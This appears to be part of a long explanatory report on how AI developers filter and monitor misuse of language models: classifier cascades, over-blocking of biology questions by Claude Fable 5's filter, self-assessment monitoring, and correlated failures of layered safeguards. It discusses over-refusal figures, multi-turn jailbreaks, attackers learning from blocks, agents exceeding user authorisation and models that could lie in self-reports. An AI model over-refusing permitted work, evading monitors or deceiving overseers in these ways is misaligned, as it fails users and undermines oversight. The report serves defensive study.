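Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) got less clear-cut results in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*. They simulated 132 conversations in which a user worked towards a harmful goal over several messages, and 146 harmless ones. They tested three guards, first on the requests alone and then on the requests and answers together. The guards could see the earlier conversation in both tests. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for requests alone and the second is for requests and answers.

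| Guard | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful conversations | Llama 3.1 8B: over-refusal | GPT-5-mini: harmful conversations | GPT-5-mini: over-refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.4% | 8.9% | 14.4% | 12.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 61.4% → 53.0% | 21.9% → 23.3% | 12.9% → 12.1% | 21.9% → 18.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 52.3% → 51.5% | 33.6% → 31.5% | 9.1% → 12.1% | 34.9% → 17.8% |
| GPT-oss-safeguard | 29.5% → 37.1% | 55.5% → 32.2% | 6.1% → 11.4% | 53.4% → 17.1% |

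Having GPT-oss-safeguard check the answer as well as the request sharply reduced over-refusal but let more harm through, which looks much like the effect of a looser threshold. Guo and colleagues ran each guard at only one setting, so we can't tell from their results whether a looser request filter would have done equally well. Cunningham and colleagues' comparison is a fairer test of how much checking the answer helps, because they first set both of their systems to refuse the same share of a public set of chats.

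The June comparison is limited as evidence about blocking for two other reasons. A flag only inserted a warning for the model, which could still answer harmfully. Some of the differences are also small. With GPT-5-mini and Llama Guard 4, the rise from 9.1% to 12.1% is an increase from 12 conversations to 16.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

Most requests are harmless, so running a large filter on every one wastes a lot of computing. A cascade runs a lightweight filter on everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to a better one. The first filter can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because a flag leads only to a second check.

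In Anthropic's first cascade, a cheap filter checked all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a better filter. The cheap filter cost about a third as much to run as the better one, so the total was 0.33 + 0.10, or about 43% of the cost of using the better filter on everything. The cheap filter accounted for more than three quarters of that total, so it was the obvious place to cut costs.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe:

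score = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations that the main model has already computed, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ turns the result into a probability, as in the reward model. The probe only multiplies and adds, which takes about 377,000 operations per token for a model with 27 billion parameters. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many.

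Training a probe to judge unfinished answers is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange. A harmful answer and a harmless one may open with the same polite sentence, and ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on that sentence. The researchers therefore gave each position t in the text a weight that depends on the probe's own score there before the final σ, written z:

weight at t = exp(z at t) / sum of exp(z) over all positions

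If z is −3 during the polite opening and 3 in the dangerous part, each position in the dangerous part counts about 400 times as much as each one in the opening. The probe can then score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, while a single confident alarm in a harmless answer is penalized heavily. The researchers also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not set off the filter.

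Anthropic tested the finished system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. Of every million queries, the probe would send about 55,000 to a larger classifier, and the system would refuse about 500 after combining the two scores. Combining them helps because the probe and the classifier make less similar mistakes than two separate classifiers do. On its own, the probe flagged more harmless science questions.

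The next table compares the four systems Cunningham and colleagues tested. A serious break is an attack that got a system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Computing cost (first = 100) | Serious breaks found | Breaks per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate request and answer filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% |
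| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The saving in cost is the clearest improvement. Anthropic puts the extra computing at roughly 1%, down from 23.7% for the 2025 version.

The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% fall by comparing 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. The fall is just under a third when the baseline is the older design as rebuilt for this study, whose refusal rate was 0.073%. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

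The evidence on robustness is weaker than it appears from the last row. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 3.7 serious breaks, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The three newer systems together had 8 breaks in 993,000 attempts, less than half the oldest system's rate, so the design probably did improve. But the contests differed in their questions and rewards, and experts working outside the contest found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, though this took a lot of effort and automated tools.

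*Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that saves computing in another way. It starts as a linear probe and adds terms for combinations of activations only while the score remains close to the middle. It did about as well as the full version while using little more computing than the plain probe. However, any cascade will miss a harmful exchange that the first check confidently scores as harmless, because the exchange never reaches the better filter.

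Larger filters are not always better. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers improved with size, but *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) describes a classifier with 395 million parameters that matched a much larger filter that wrote out its reasoning before deciding. When false positives were strictly limited, the smaller classifier caught considerably more harmful content. The paper suggests that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help, so the result may not hold for disguised requests.

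### The price of a threshold: Claude Fable 5

A simple calculation shows why a developer might block requests that are almost certainly innocent. Let q be the chance that a request is harmful, M the cost of missing a harmful one, and F the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is worthwhile when qM is larger than (1 − q)F, which means when

q > F / (F + M)

If missing a harmful request is as bad as blocking a harmless one, the filter should block requests that are at least 50% likely to be harmful. If a miss is a thousand times as bad, the threshold drops to 0.1%, and nearly everyone blocked near it will be innocent. Passing the request to a weaker model lowers the threshold further, because the user still gets an answer and a wrongful block does less harm.

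Anthropic reasoned similarly about Fable 5, although it published no such numbers. When it released the model on June 9, 2026, it sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it no longer trusted that to be enough, because the new model was better at real laboratory problems and well-resourced groups might try to use it. A more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

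Anthropic said its filters were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average includes users who never ask about biology, so the rate may be higher among those who do. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* (2026), an early test with no named author, put 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions to the model through Anthropic's coding tool.

| Subject | Questions blocked |
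| --- | --- |
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The gap between high-school biology and virology could be due to chance, since each subject had only 15 questions, but the test leaves little doubt that the filter was blocking biology as a whole. In the coding tool, a block appeared as an error that could halt a longer job. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports similar complaints from users whose sessions stopped partway through a task.

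Two months later, Anthropic narrowed the filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) says that staff spent several weeks rewriting the filter's policy to describe harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then retrained the filter on new data produced from the policy. In Anthropic's tests, biology requests went to the weaker model about 85% less often. Fable 5 could now help far more with lab results, symptoms, coursework and clinical tasks. Virology, toxicology and molecular design requests still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so professional researchers gained little.

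The only evidence that protection held is Anthropic's statement that it verified the new filter would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. Anthropic doesn't give a miss rate for either version, the number of test cases, or any results from people trying to break the new filter. It gave more evidence when the model launched, at least for hacking. Outsiders spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

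A developer can cut false positives by raising the threshold, by training a more accurate filter, or by deciding that some of the blocked material is acceptable. Raising the threshold lets more harmful material through, but a more accurate filter can cut false positives without doing so. The August revision changed both the policy and the filter, and the 85% figure doesn't separate their effects.

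It is still quite possible that Anthropic lost little protection. If the new filter catches everything dangerous that the old one caught, and people kept asking the same kinds of question, then at least 85% of the requests blocked at launch were ones Anthropic is willing to let Fable 5 answer. That is easy to believe, because the old filter blocked every question in a high-school biology test. But the new filter could also have cut false positives by 85% while missing twice as many dangerous requests as the old one, and nothing Anthropic published rules that out.

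Anthropic replaced its hacking filter with a stricter one in July, after researchers at Amazon found a way past it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, the new filter blocked that method more than 99% of the time but flagged harmless requests more often in routine coding and debugging. In September, Anthropic said that Fable 5.1's filters raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, though more than Opus 5's.

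### Where the harm depends on the person

Filters work best when a developer can name the dangerous material in a policy and the text shows whether it is present. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks, few people need them, and failing to block them could be catastrophic. A developer can therefore accept many wrongful blocks, especially if a weaker model can answer the blocked requests instead.

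Even in some of these fields, whether a request is harmful depends on context. Anthropic sorts hacking requests into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. The second group includes breaking into a system to test its defences. Anthropic says the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in who is doing the work and with whose permission, and the filter cannot reliably determine either from a request. Anthropic therefore blocks the whole group for ordinary users until it has better ways to restrict access to people it trusts. The policy does not cover fraud that involves no malware, so this filter would not be meant to catch the email that pretends to be from a bank.

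Filters work much less well for advice to a person in distress. Someone who asks how long a person can safely go without eating might be preparing for a religious fast, or might be a teenager with an eating disorder. A filter that blocks the question fails the first person and may keep the second, whom it is meant to protect, from getting help. Passing the question to a weaker model doesn't help either, because the danger does not come from the model having too much knowledge. Anthropic used the system prompt and further training to address Fable 5's weaker answers about self-harm.

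Harm can also build up over a conversation in which no single message looks alarming. In the study by Guo and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers in 10% of cases when the user stated the whole aim at once, and in 86% when the user approached it in steps. Both Llama Guard models checked the full conversation and still failed to prevent harmful answers in more than half of the stepwise cases.

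Guo and colleagues did better with a small monitor that could go beyond flagging and tell the main model to ask about the user's purpose, leave out certain details, suggest another goal or refuse. They trained it with a reward for preventing harm and for not intervening in harmless conversations. With Llama, harmful conversations fell to 9.8%, while over-refusal rose only from 8.9% to 11.6%. The monitor added 34% to the time per turn, compared with 90% for GPT-oss-safeguard.

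The monitor had an advantage because it was trained on scenarios much like those in the test. On tasks adapted from an unrelated benchmark, it still reduced the share of harmful conversations with Llama from 73% to 15%, compared with 33% for the best guard. All the users were simulated, and the harmful ones had malicious goals. Asking a question before refusing also seems a sensible way to treat someone in distress, but the study did not test that.

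## Monitoring after release

Unlike a filter, monitoring has hours or days to compare many conversations, but by then the user already has the answer.

### From a flag to a closed account

Suppose a fraudster has got past the filters and obtained a convincing email that poses as a bank. The developer first has to choose which conversations to check. Checking a random sample takes few resources and gives a good estimate of how common misuse is, but it often misses a particular person. If the developer checks 1% of conversations, a fraudster with 20 conversations has an 82% chance that none of them is checked. Scanning every conversation avoids this problem but requires a detector that uses very little compute.

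An automated system then scores the chosen conversations, sometimes within moments of each answer. According to *Building safeguards for Claude*, Anthropic runs several classifiers at once, each designed to detect one kind of violation. The classifiers are Claude models, some specially trained for the task and others given written instructions.

Next, the developer combines the scores for each account or organisation and looks for links between accounts, such as identical prompts. Anthropic does this nightly for one of its systems, so a flag can wait up to a day. People then read the most serious cases, and how long that takes depends on the queue. The September alert about one of OpenAI's own agents presumably went to the front of the queue, but OpenAI still took two and a half hours to stop the work.

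The reviewer may clear, suspend or close the account, or warn the user. Anthropic can also switch off a single tool for accounts that show signs of misuse. In severe cases the developer refers the matter to the police or a child-protection body, whose response takes even longer. The developer may also fix the filter or the model, which can take from hours to weeks.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a setting meant only for internal use switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic. Without those logs, the later review had to start from raw transcripts. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent in the affected period, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff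 read the 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Automated scoring made the review feasible by leaving staff only 92 transcripts to read. How reassuring the result is depends on how much misuse Sonnet 5 missed, which can't be measured by reading only the transcripts it flagged.

### What late action can still prevent

Closing the fraudster's account may still stop the next thousand emails. How many it stops depends on how quickly the fraudster comes back. Suppose the fraudster gets harmful answers at a steady rate, the developer closes each account after d days, and opening a new one takes g days. Over many rounds, monitoring prevents this share of the harmful answers:

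g / (d + g)

| Time until the account closes | Time until the user returns | Harmful answers prevented |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 days | 1 hour | 2% |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 50% |
| 14 days | 30 days | 68% |
| 2 days | 30 days | 94% |

If a new account takes an hour to open, even very fast detection prevents only half of the answers. Slow detection prevents more than half if banned users find it hard to return, which is a good argument for identity checks. The formula is crude, because some people give up after one ban and others learn how to avoid detection. It also counts an answer as prevented even if the fraudster gets it from another company's model.

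Monitoring works best against harms that require repetition or scale, such as spam, fraud and long hacking campaigns, and least well against harms that require only one answer. If someone obtains working instructions for a nerve agent, closing the account two days later changes very little, although a referral to the police might still matter.

### A model that assesses its own conversations

Scanning every conversation with a separate large classifier is expensive because the classifier has to reread the whole text. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic avoids this. After Claude answers, the system adds a short instruction to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should look at it and whether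 Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation.

This takes little computing because the model has already processed the conversation and keeps the intermediate results in memory, in the KV cache. It only has to read the instruction and write a few tokens. The extra computing on real traffic is under 2%, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method. Users never see the assessment, and it does not become part of the conversation that follows.

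Anthropic trained Claude for this in two stages. In the first, Claude learned to imitate example assessments that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, had written using the full safety rules. This stage trained Claude only on the assessments, not on the rest of each conversation, so that it would not learn to produce the harmful material there. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded Claude for using the correct format, flagging correctly, identifying the right category and subcategory of harm, stating correctly whether it had refused, and giving a priority score close to the stronger model's.

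On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another detector, so they leave out any harmful conversations that both missed.

The gap could be large. Let s be the share of harmful conversations that the stronger classifier finds, and u the share of the remaining ones that self-assessment finds. If all of the stronger classifier's flags are right, the true detection rate is

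0.78s + u(1 − s)

Self-assessment's measured detection rate of 78% covers only the harmful conversations that the reference labels identify. If the labels identify 90% of all harmful conversations and self-assessment catches none of the rest, its true detection rate is 70%. If they identify only 60%, the true rate is 47%. The measurement can also understate self-assessment's performance, because a harmful conversation that only self-assessment notices would count as a false positive.

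Some evidence suggests that u is above zero. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. In the largest case that 凤凰网 describes, a single API customer accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, and Anthropic passed the evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, self-assessment helped uncover a group using Claude's coding tool to automate romance scams. It also revealed attempts to extract Claude's reasoning in order to copy the model, and cases in which Claude, working as an agent, did things its user had not authorised.

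Self-assessment also seems to work on harms that were missing from its training data. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from that data, detection of those harms barely fell, and for fraud it stayed at roughly 80–90% or higher. Models already encounter fraud in their broad pretraining data, so this is weaker evidence about truly new kinds of misuse. Detection also improves with model size. In a test of four sizes, the smallest model caught about 16% of violations and the largest caught 96%, at the same false positive rate.

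Using self-assessment to block conversations live reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers can learn from a block which wording to change. Flagging conversations silently doesn't give them this information. They can learn something from an account ban, but it comes late and doesn't point to any particular message.

Having Claude assess its own conversations has two weaknesses. Claude learned from a stronger model's assessments, so it probably has the same blind spots as that model. A future model that deceived its user could also lie in its report on the conversation. Self-assessment is therefore better suited to detecting misuse by users than misbehavior by Claude.

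### Patterns across many conversations

Some misuse looks harmless when each conversation is reviewed separately. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and later, in a separate conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. Together these questions might be the start of an attack, though a network administrator could ask either one.

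Grouping conversations by account also improves precision, which is low for any detector when harm is rare. Suppose a million accounts have ten conversations each, and 100 of those accounts are harmful in every conversation. If a detector catches 78% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, under 1% of its flags will be correct. But if the developer reviews only accounts with at least three flags, nearly all of the 100 harmful accounts will qualify, along with about 114 harmless ones, so almost half of the accounts under review will be harmful.

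This calculation wrongly assumes that false alarms occur at random. A toxicologist may set off the same alarm ten times in a day for the same innocent reason. The rule also has to allow for an account's size, since a business with 10,000 harmless conversations a day would collect about 100 false flags. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic groups its flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in a day to its safety team. An administrator can add a note naming the system that legitimate security testers are allowed to study. Claude then stops flagging work on that system but still flags attacks on others.

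Grouping flags misses any conversation that raised no flag. Anthropic's Clio groups the conversations themselves, so nobody has to decide beforehand what to look for (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024, *Clio*). A model first summarises what each conversation is about. The system turns each summary into a list of numbers, with similar summaries getting similar numbers, and uses these to sort the summaries into clusters. A model then gives each cluster a title and description, and the system arranges the clusters into a hierarchy that analysts can browse. A run over 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for guessing.

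In one cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on a single topic. No individual conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but an investigation showed that the accounts were coordinated, and Anthropic removed them. In another cluster, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt to get sexually explicit role-play. Clio groups text by meaning, so it caught some networks that a search for matching phrases would have missed because their wording varied.

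Clio is much less useful for rare harms. It finds patterns across many conversations, so a single request for help with a weapon may never form a cluster. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that it can't prove that a kind of misuse isn't happening. Anthropic does not automatically ban accounts based on a cluster. To catch a single extreme case, a developer still needs something like self-assessment, which looks at every conversation.

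### Setting the alarm threshold

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, describe a way to choose a monitor's threshold with a statistical guarantee. A separate model scores how safe the conversation looks at each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score drops below the threshold. The alarm can stop the answer, trigger a better classifier or send the case to a person.

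To set the threshold, the developer takes n conversations that people have already judged harmless and counts how many false alarms, a, each possible threshold would cause. It then uses the highest threshold for which

(a + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the false positive rate the developer will accept. The extra 1 stands for the next conversation, which the method counts as a false alarm in advance. With ε at 1%, a set of 999 harmless conversations allows 9 false alarms. A set of fewer than 99 allows no useful threshold at all. On average over the sets the developer might have drawn, the false positive rate will then be at most ε.

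A limit on false alarms that holds on average can still be exceeded when the threshold is set using an unlucky sample of conversations. A stricter version holds with a chosen confidence, such as 95%, but needs more data. A 1% limit at 95% confidence requires about 300 harmless conversations, even if the threshold causes no false alarms among them.

A developer can choose ε based on how many cases its reviewers can read. If they can read 500 a day and the service handles a million conversations a day, ε has to be about 0.05%, and the developer needs at least 1,999 harmless examples.

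In tests on harmful conversations, false alarms stayed within the chosen limit. The share of harmful cases caught was close to 100% with a classifier trained for the task, but stayed below 80% with the general-purpose Llama Guard on conversations from a red-teaming exercise. A developer can use the method to guarantee a limit on either false alarms or misses, but not both.

The main assumption is that the labelled conversations come from the same distribution as the ones the monitor will see. A new feature or a new group of customers can make this false. The assumption is fairly reasonable for the false alarm rate, which depends only on harmless users, most of whom aren't trying to fool anyone. It is much harder to accept for misses, because attackers change their methods once the old ones stop working. The developer would also need many labelled examples of harm, which are scarce for the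 worst kinds.

### From detected misuse to a repair

Once reviewers know what the safeguards missed, they can add similar cases to a filter's training data, rewrite its policy, change the system prompt or retrain the model. These changes affect everyone who tries the same thing, whereas closing an account stops only one user.

Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to look for such misses systematically. They had a Claude model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared each cluster's average rating with how often Anthropic's classifiers flagged its conversations. The two generally agreed (a correlation of 0.71), and the disagreements pointed to possible classifier errors. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. They also flagged harmless material, including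 requests for help with a CV and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. The comparison treats the Claude ratings as correct, so, like the 78% figure, it cannot reveal harms that both systems overlook.

The time needed to fix a problem varies widely with the kind of repair. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt on the night it recognised the sycophancy problem, and restoring the older model took about a day. Retraining a filter takes longer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government imposed export controls on the model on June 12, three days after its release, in response to the Amazon researchers' discovery. Anthropic had a new classifier ready by June 30, so the repair took at most three weeks.

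Those three weeks are the best-documented repair time for a filter, but they exclude the hardest part, which is detection. Outside researchers reported the weakness, so we don't know how long it might have taken to find through monitoring. Anthropic had also suspended access for all users on June 12 because it could not check their nationality, so nobody could exploit the gap while engineers worked. Normally a model stays on sale during a repair. The new classifier's success against the reported technique is also weak evidence of how well it handles variations.

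The episode also raised the question of which discoveries warrant such a response. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models could find the same software flaws that the Amazon researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify. Anthropic and its partners have since proposed rating each jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily it can be turned into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic promises to begin preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, and it is setting up a team to monitor jailbreak reporting channels around the clock.

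### Private conversations

Developers must store conversations to compare them over time, but many businesses pay for services that store nothing. Under these zero-retention agreements, a developer can check each request as it arrives but can't compare it with earlier ones. Tamkin and colleagues excluded trusted organisations with such agreements from Clio.

With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for business customers too. Anthropic deletes the data automatically after that, unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. If an attacker spreads the work over several months and none of it is flagged, the earliest data could therefore be gone before the work is finished.

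Banks, hospitals and law firms found even 30-day retention difficult. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a compromise worked out with more than 100 of them. The customer keeps the records in its own cloud storage under its own encryption keys, and automated systems scan a rolling window of them for signs of serious misuse or stolen passwords. Flags go to the customer's staff, with no review by Anthropic employees. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 with zero retention. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the public beta opened in November. Some customers may therefore have gone almost three months without any comparison across sessions.

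This arrangement should work well against a thief with stolen credentials, a dishonest employee or an agent that exceeds its instructions, because the customer wants to stop them. It offers much less protection if the customer is misusing the model, since the warning goes to the offender. It also makes it harder to fix filters after an attack is detected. Pogorelec notes that the alerts contain no prompts or answers, and that Anthropic cannot use the conversations to train models or classifiers. A bank may learn that someone attacked it in a new way while the filter that missed the attack remains unchanged.

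OpenAI's alternative, Private Safety Processing, sends the company a narrowly defined safety signal without the underlying text, so OpenAI would at least know that something had happened. When Axios reported on it in August, OpenAI was still testing the system with early customers. Neither company's scheme covers ordinary consumers, whose conversations remain open to monitoring.

Monitoring reduces users' privacy even when it works as intended. When Anthropic uses Clio to study general usage, it instructs the model to leave private details out of summaries, drops clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and has a model remove any cluster description that still contains private information. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private data in the final clusters. But when Anthropic uses Clio to find misuse, it switches off the minimum cluster size and the final check, and authorised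 staff can trace results back to individual accounts so that they can ban them. The audit's finding therefore doesn't apply to this use of Clio.

Even the more private version has no formal guarantee of privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from summaries like Clio's, points out that the last safeguard is a model that grades each summary's privacy from 1 to 5. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that private details could get through if several protections failed on the same text, and that some users may find the system invasive.

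### Reading enforcement counts

Developers often report the results of monitoring as the number of accounts they closed or operations they disrupted. This number depends on how many people misuse the service, how many of them the developer catches, how strict its rules are and how many accounts each person opens. If bans double from one year to the next, misuse may have doubled, or detection may have improved while misuse stayed the same. The count also includes every repeat ban, so a fraudster who returns 50 times adds 50 bans, and it leaves out people whom safeguards deter from trying.

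The number of closed accounts is also a poor measure of how serious the abuse was. The API customer with more than 100,000 child-abuse violations may count as one closed account, while a spam network could count as hundreds.

Case studies have a different problem, because developers choose which ones to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and describes them as the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. Apart from one attempt to copy a model, none of the misuse involved Fable or Mythos-class models. The stronger safeguards on those models may have worked, but Fable 5 was available for only about two of the nine months, and investigators may need longer than that to uncover a careful operation.

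Developers cannot estimate the harm prevented from ban counts alone, because they would also need to know what the banned users would have done next, whether they got the same help elsewhere, and how often the answers led to actual harm. Developers could still publish more useful figures from data they already have: the time from an account's first violation to its closure, the number of harmful answers it received during that time, and the share of banned users who return. They could also regularly judge random samples of conversations, using the same rules each time, to see whether misuse was becoming rarer or they were merely closing more accounts.

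## What the layers achieve together

The share of harmful requests that gets past both a developer's filter and its model's refusals depends on whether the two safeguards miss the same requests. A developer may therefore know how often each one fails without knowing how often both fail on the same request.

### How miss rates combine

Suppose a request filter and an answer filter each miss 10% of harmful cases. If their misses are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. In general, for layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂, the share of cases that both miss is

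p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

φ (phi) is the correlation between the layers' misses. It is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when the layers miss exactly the same cases. If each layer misses 10% of cases, the square root is 0.09, so with a φ of 0.3 the share of cases that both miss is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09, or 3.7%.

| φ | Cases both filters miss | Share of the request filter's misses that the answer filter also misses |
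| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 64% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

The last column shows what the answer filter adds. Tested alone, it misses 10% of harmful cases. Placed behind the request filter at a φ of 0.3, it misses 37% of the cases that reach it, because the request filter has already removed most of the easy ones. It still stops the other 63%, but a developer who multiplied the two filters' separate miss rates would have expected it to stop 90%.

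A less accurate layer can therefore be the better one to add. An answer filter that misses 30% of harmful cases, independently of the request filter, leaves 3% uncaught by either, compared with 3.7% for the filter that misses only 10%.

The value of φ can be misleading when the miss rates differ. With rates of 10% and 30%, φ cannot go above 0.51, and at that value the weaker filter misses everything the stronger one misses, so it adds nothing. The share in the last column is easier to interpret.

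Filters with different designs can also have correlated failures. Suppose 90% of harmful requests are undisguised and each filter misses 2% of them, while the other 10% are well disguised and each filter misses 82% of those. Each filter then misses 10% overall. Even if the filters fail independently within each group, both will miss 6.8% of all harmful requests, which is a correlation (φ) of 0.64 between their misses. Two companies could get this result with filters built on entirely different principles, because the same requests are hard for both filters to detect.

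### The argument from shared causes

Dung and Mai (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that the risk from AI depends heavily on whether safety techniques fail under the same conditions. They compare one technique that has a 1% chance of failing with ten that each have a 10% chance. If the ten fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, it is 10%, which is worse than using the single technique.

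They list seven conditions that could defeat several techniques at once:

- Developers are unwilling to accept the cost of safety.
- AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to pretend that they share their developers' goals.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly.
- Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.
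- A model draws dangerous lessons from its safety training and applies them in new situations.

Dung and Mai then judged seven alignment techniques against each condition. They found RLHF vulnerable to all of them except the cost of safety and collusion. Extreme ability is a problem for RLHF because people can't give accurate feedback on work far beyond their own skills. Training on an AI's feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, have much the same weaknesses. They are also vulnerable to collusion, and for them the main worry about ability is a sudden jump. A developer who combines these two techniques with RLHF would gain little extra protection under most of these conditions. Debate, in which two models argue before a judge, and representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity directly, complement each other much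 better. Dung and Mai rate both as clearly vulnerable only to dangerous generalisation.

This argument is based on how the techniques work and includes no measurements. A technique counts as vulnerable to a condition if it has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition, so two techniques can be rated as sharing a weakness even if one fails 5% of the time and the other 60%. The ratings are also debatable. The paper's table lists iterated amplification as having no problems with deception or collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both.

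More importantly for a commercial chatbot, Dung and Mai consider only ways of training or designing a model, not monitoring. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that a second round of feedback training will catch what the first one missed. It doesn't settle how much protection a filter adds to trained refusal or to another filter, but this can be measured.

### An experiment with seven safeguards

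Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model that often gives harmful answers, and repeated the experiment with Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses more readily. The strongest safeguard was an 8-billion-parameter guard model that checked requests and answers. The others were two probes at different depths of the main model, a filter for improbable text, a simpler check for unusual tokens, a system prompt that encouraged refusal, and an aggregator that ran several slightly altered copies of a request and followed the majority of the answers. An automated attacker with information about which safeguard it faced tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests.

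Two safeguards can fail together when a single prompt gets past both, or when an attacker who adapts to each separately gets the same harmful request past both using different prompts. The formula for joint misses requires the rate at which a single prompt gets past both, because every layer of a working system faces the same prompt. Researchers who attack each safeguard separately measure only whether the same requests can get past both with some prompt.

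Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment gives no evidence that any two of the safeguards they tested share a weakness of their own. When they attacked the safeguards separately, the results were correlated, with φ between 0.49 and 0.65 for the fifteen pairs that did not include the guard model. But when they ran the same attack several times on Vicuna with no safeguard, the results of any two runs had an average φ of 0.62. This is the study's null model, the level of agreement to expect when the safeguards contribute nothing. Only five of all 21 pairs exceeded it, by at most 0.026, which is well within the variation between runs.

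Most of the correlation arose because some requests were easy to get answered whatever the safeguard, and others were hard. Adjusting for how often the unprotected model answered each request reduced the average φ for the fifteen pairs from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. On Llama it fell from 0.285 to 0.187, or 34%, but the attack succeeded so rarely there that the null model was too unstable to be useful.

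The layers are still not independent. A request that gets past two safeguards because it is easy does as much damage as one that gets past because of a shared flaw, but the cause affects what a developer should do. If the problem is how readily the model answers certain requests, training it on those requests may help more than replacing one filter with another of a different design. Alotaibi and Ahmed had expected the safeguards to fail together because they all surround the same model, a view close to Dung and Mai's. Their results are consistent with that explanation but can also be explained without it.

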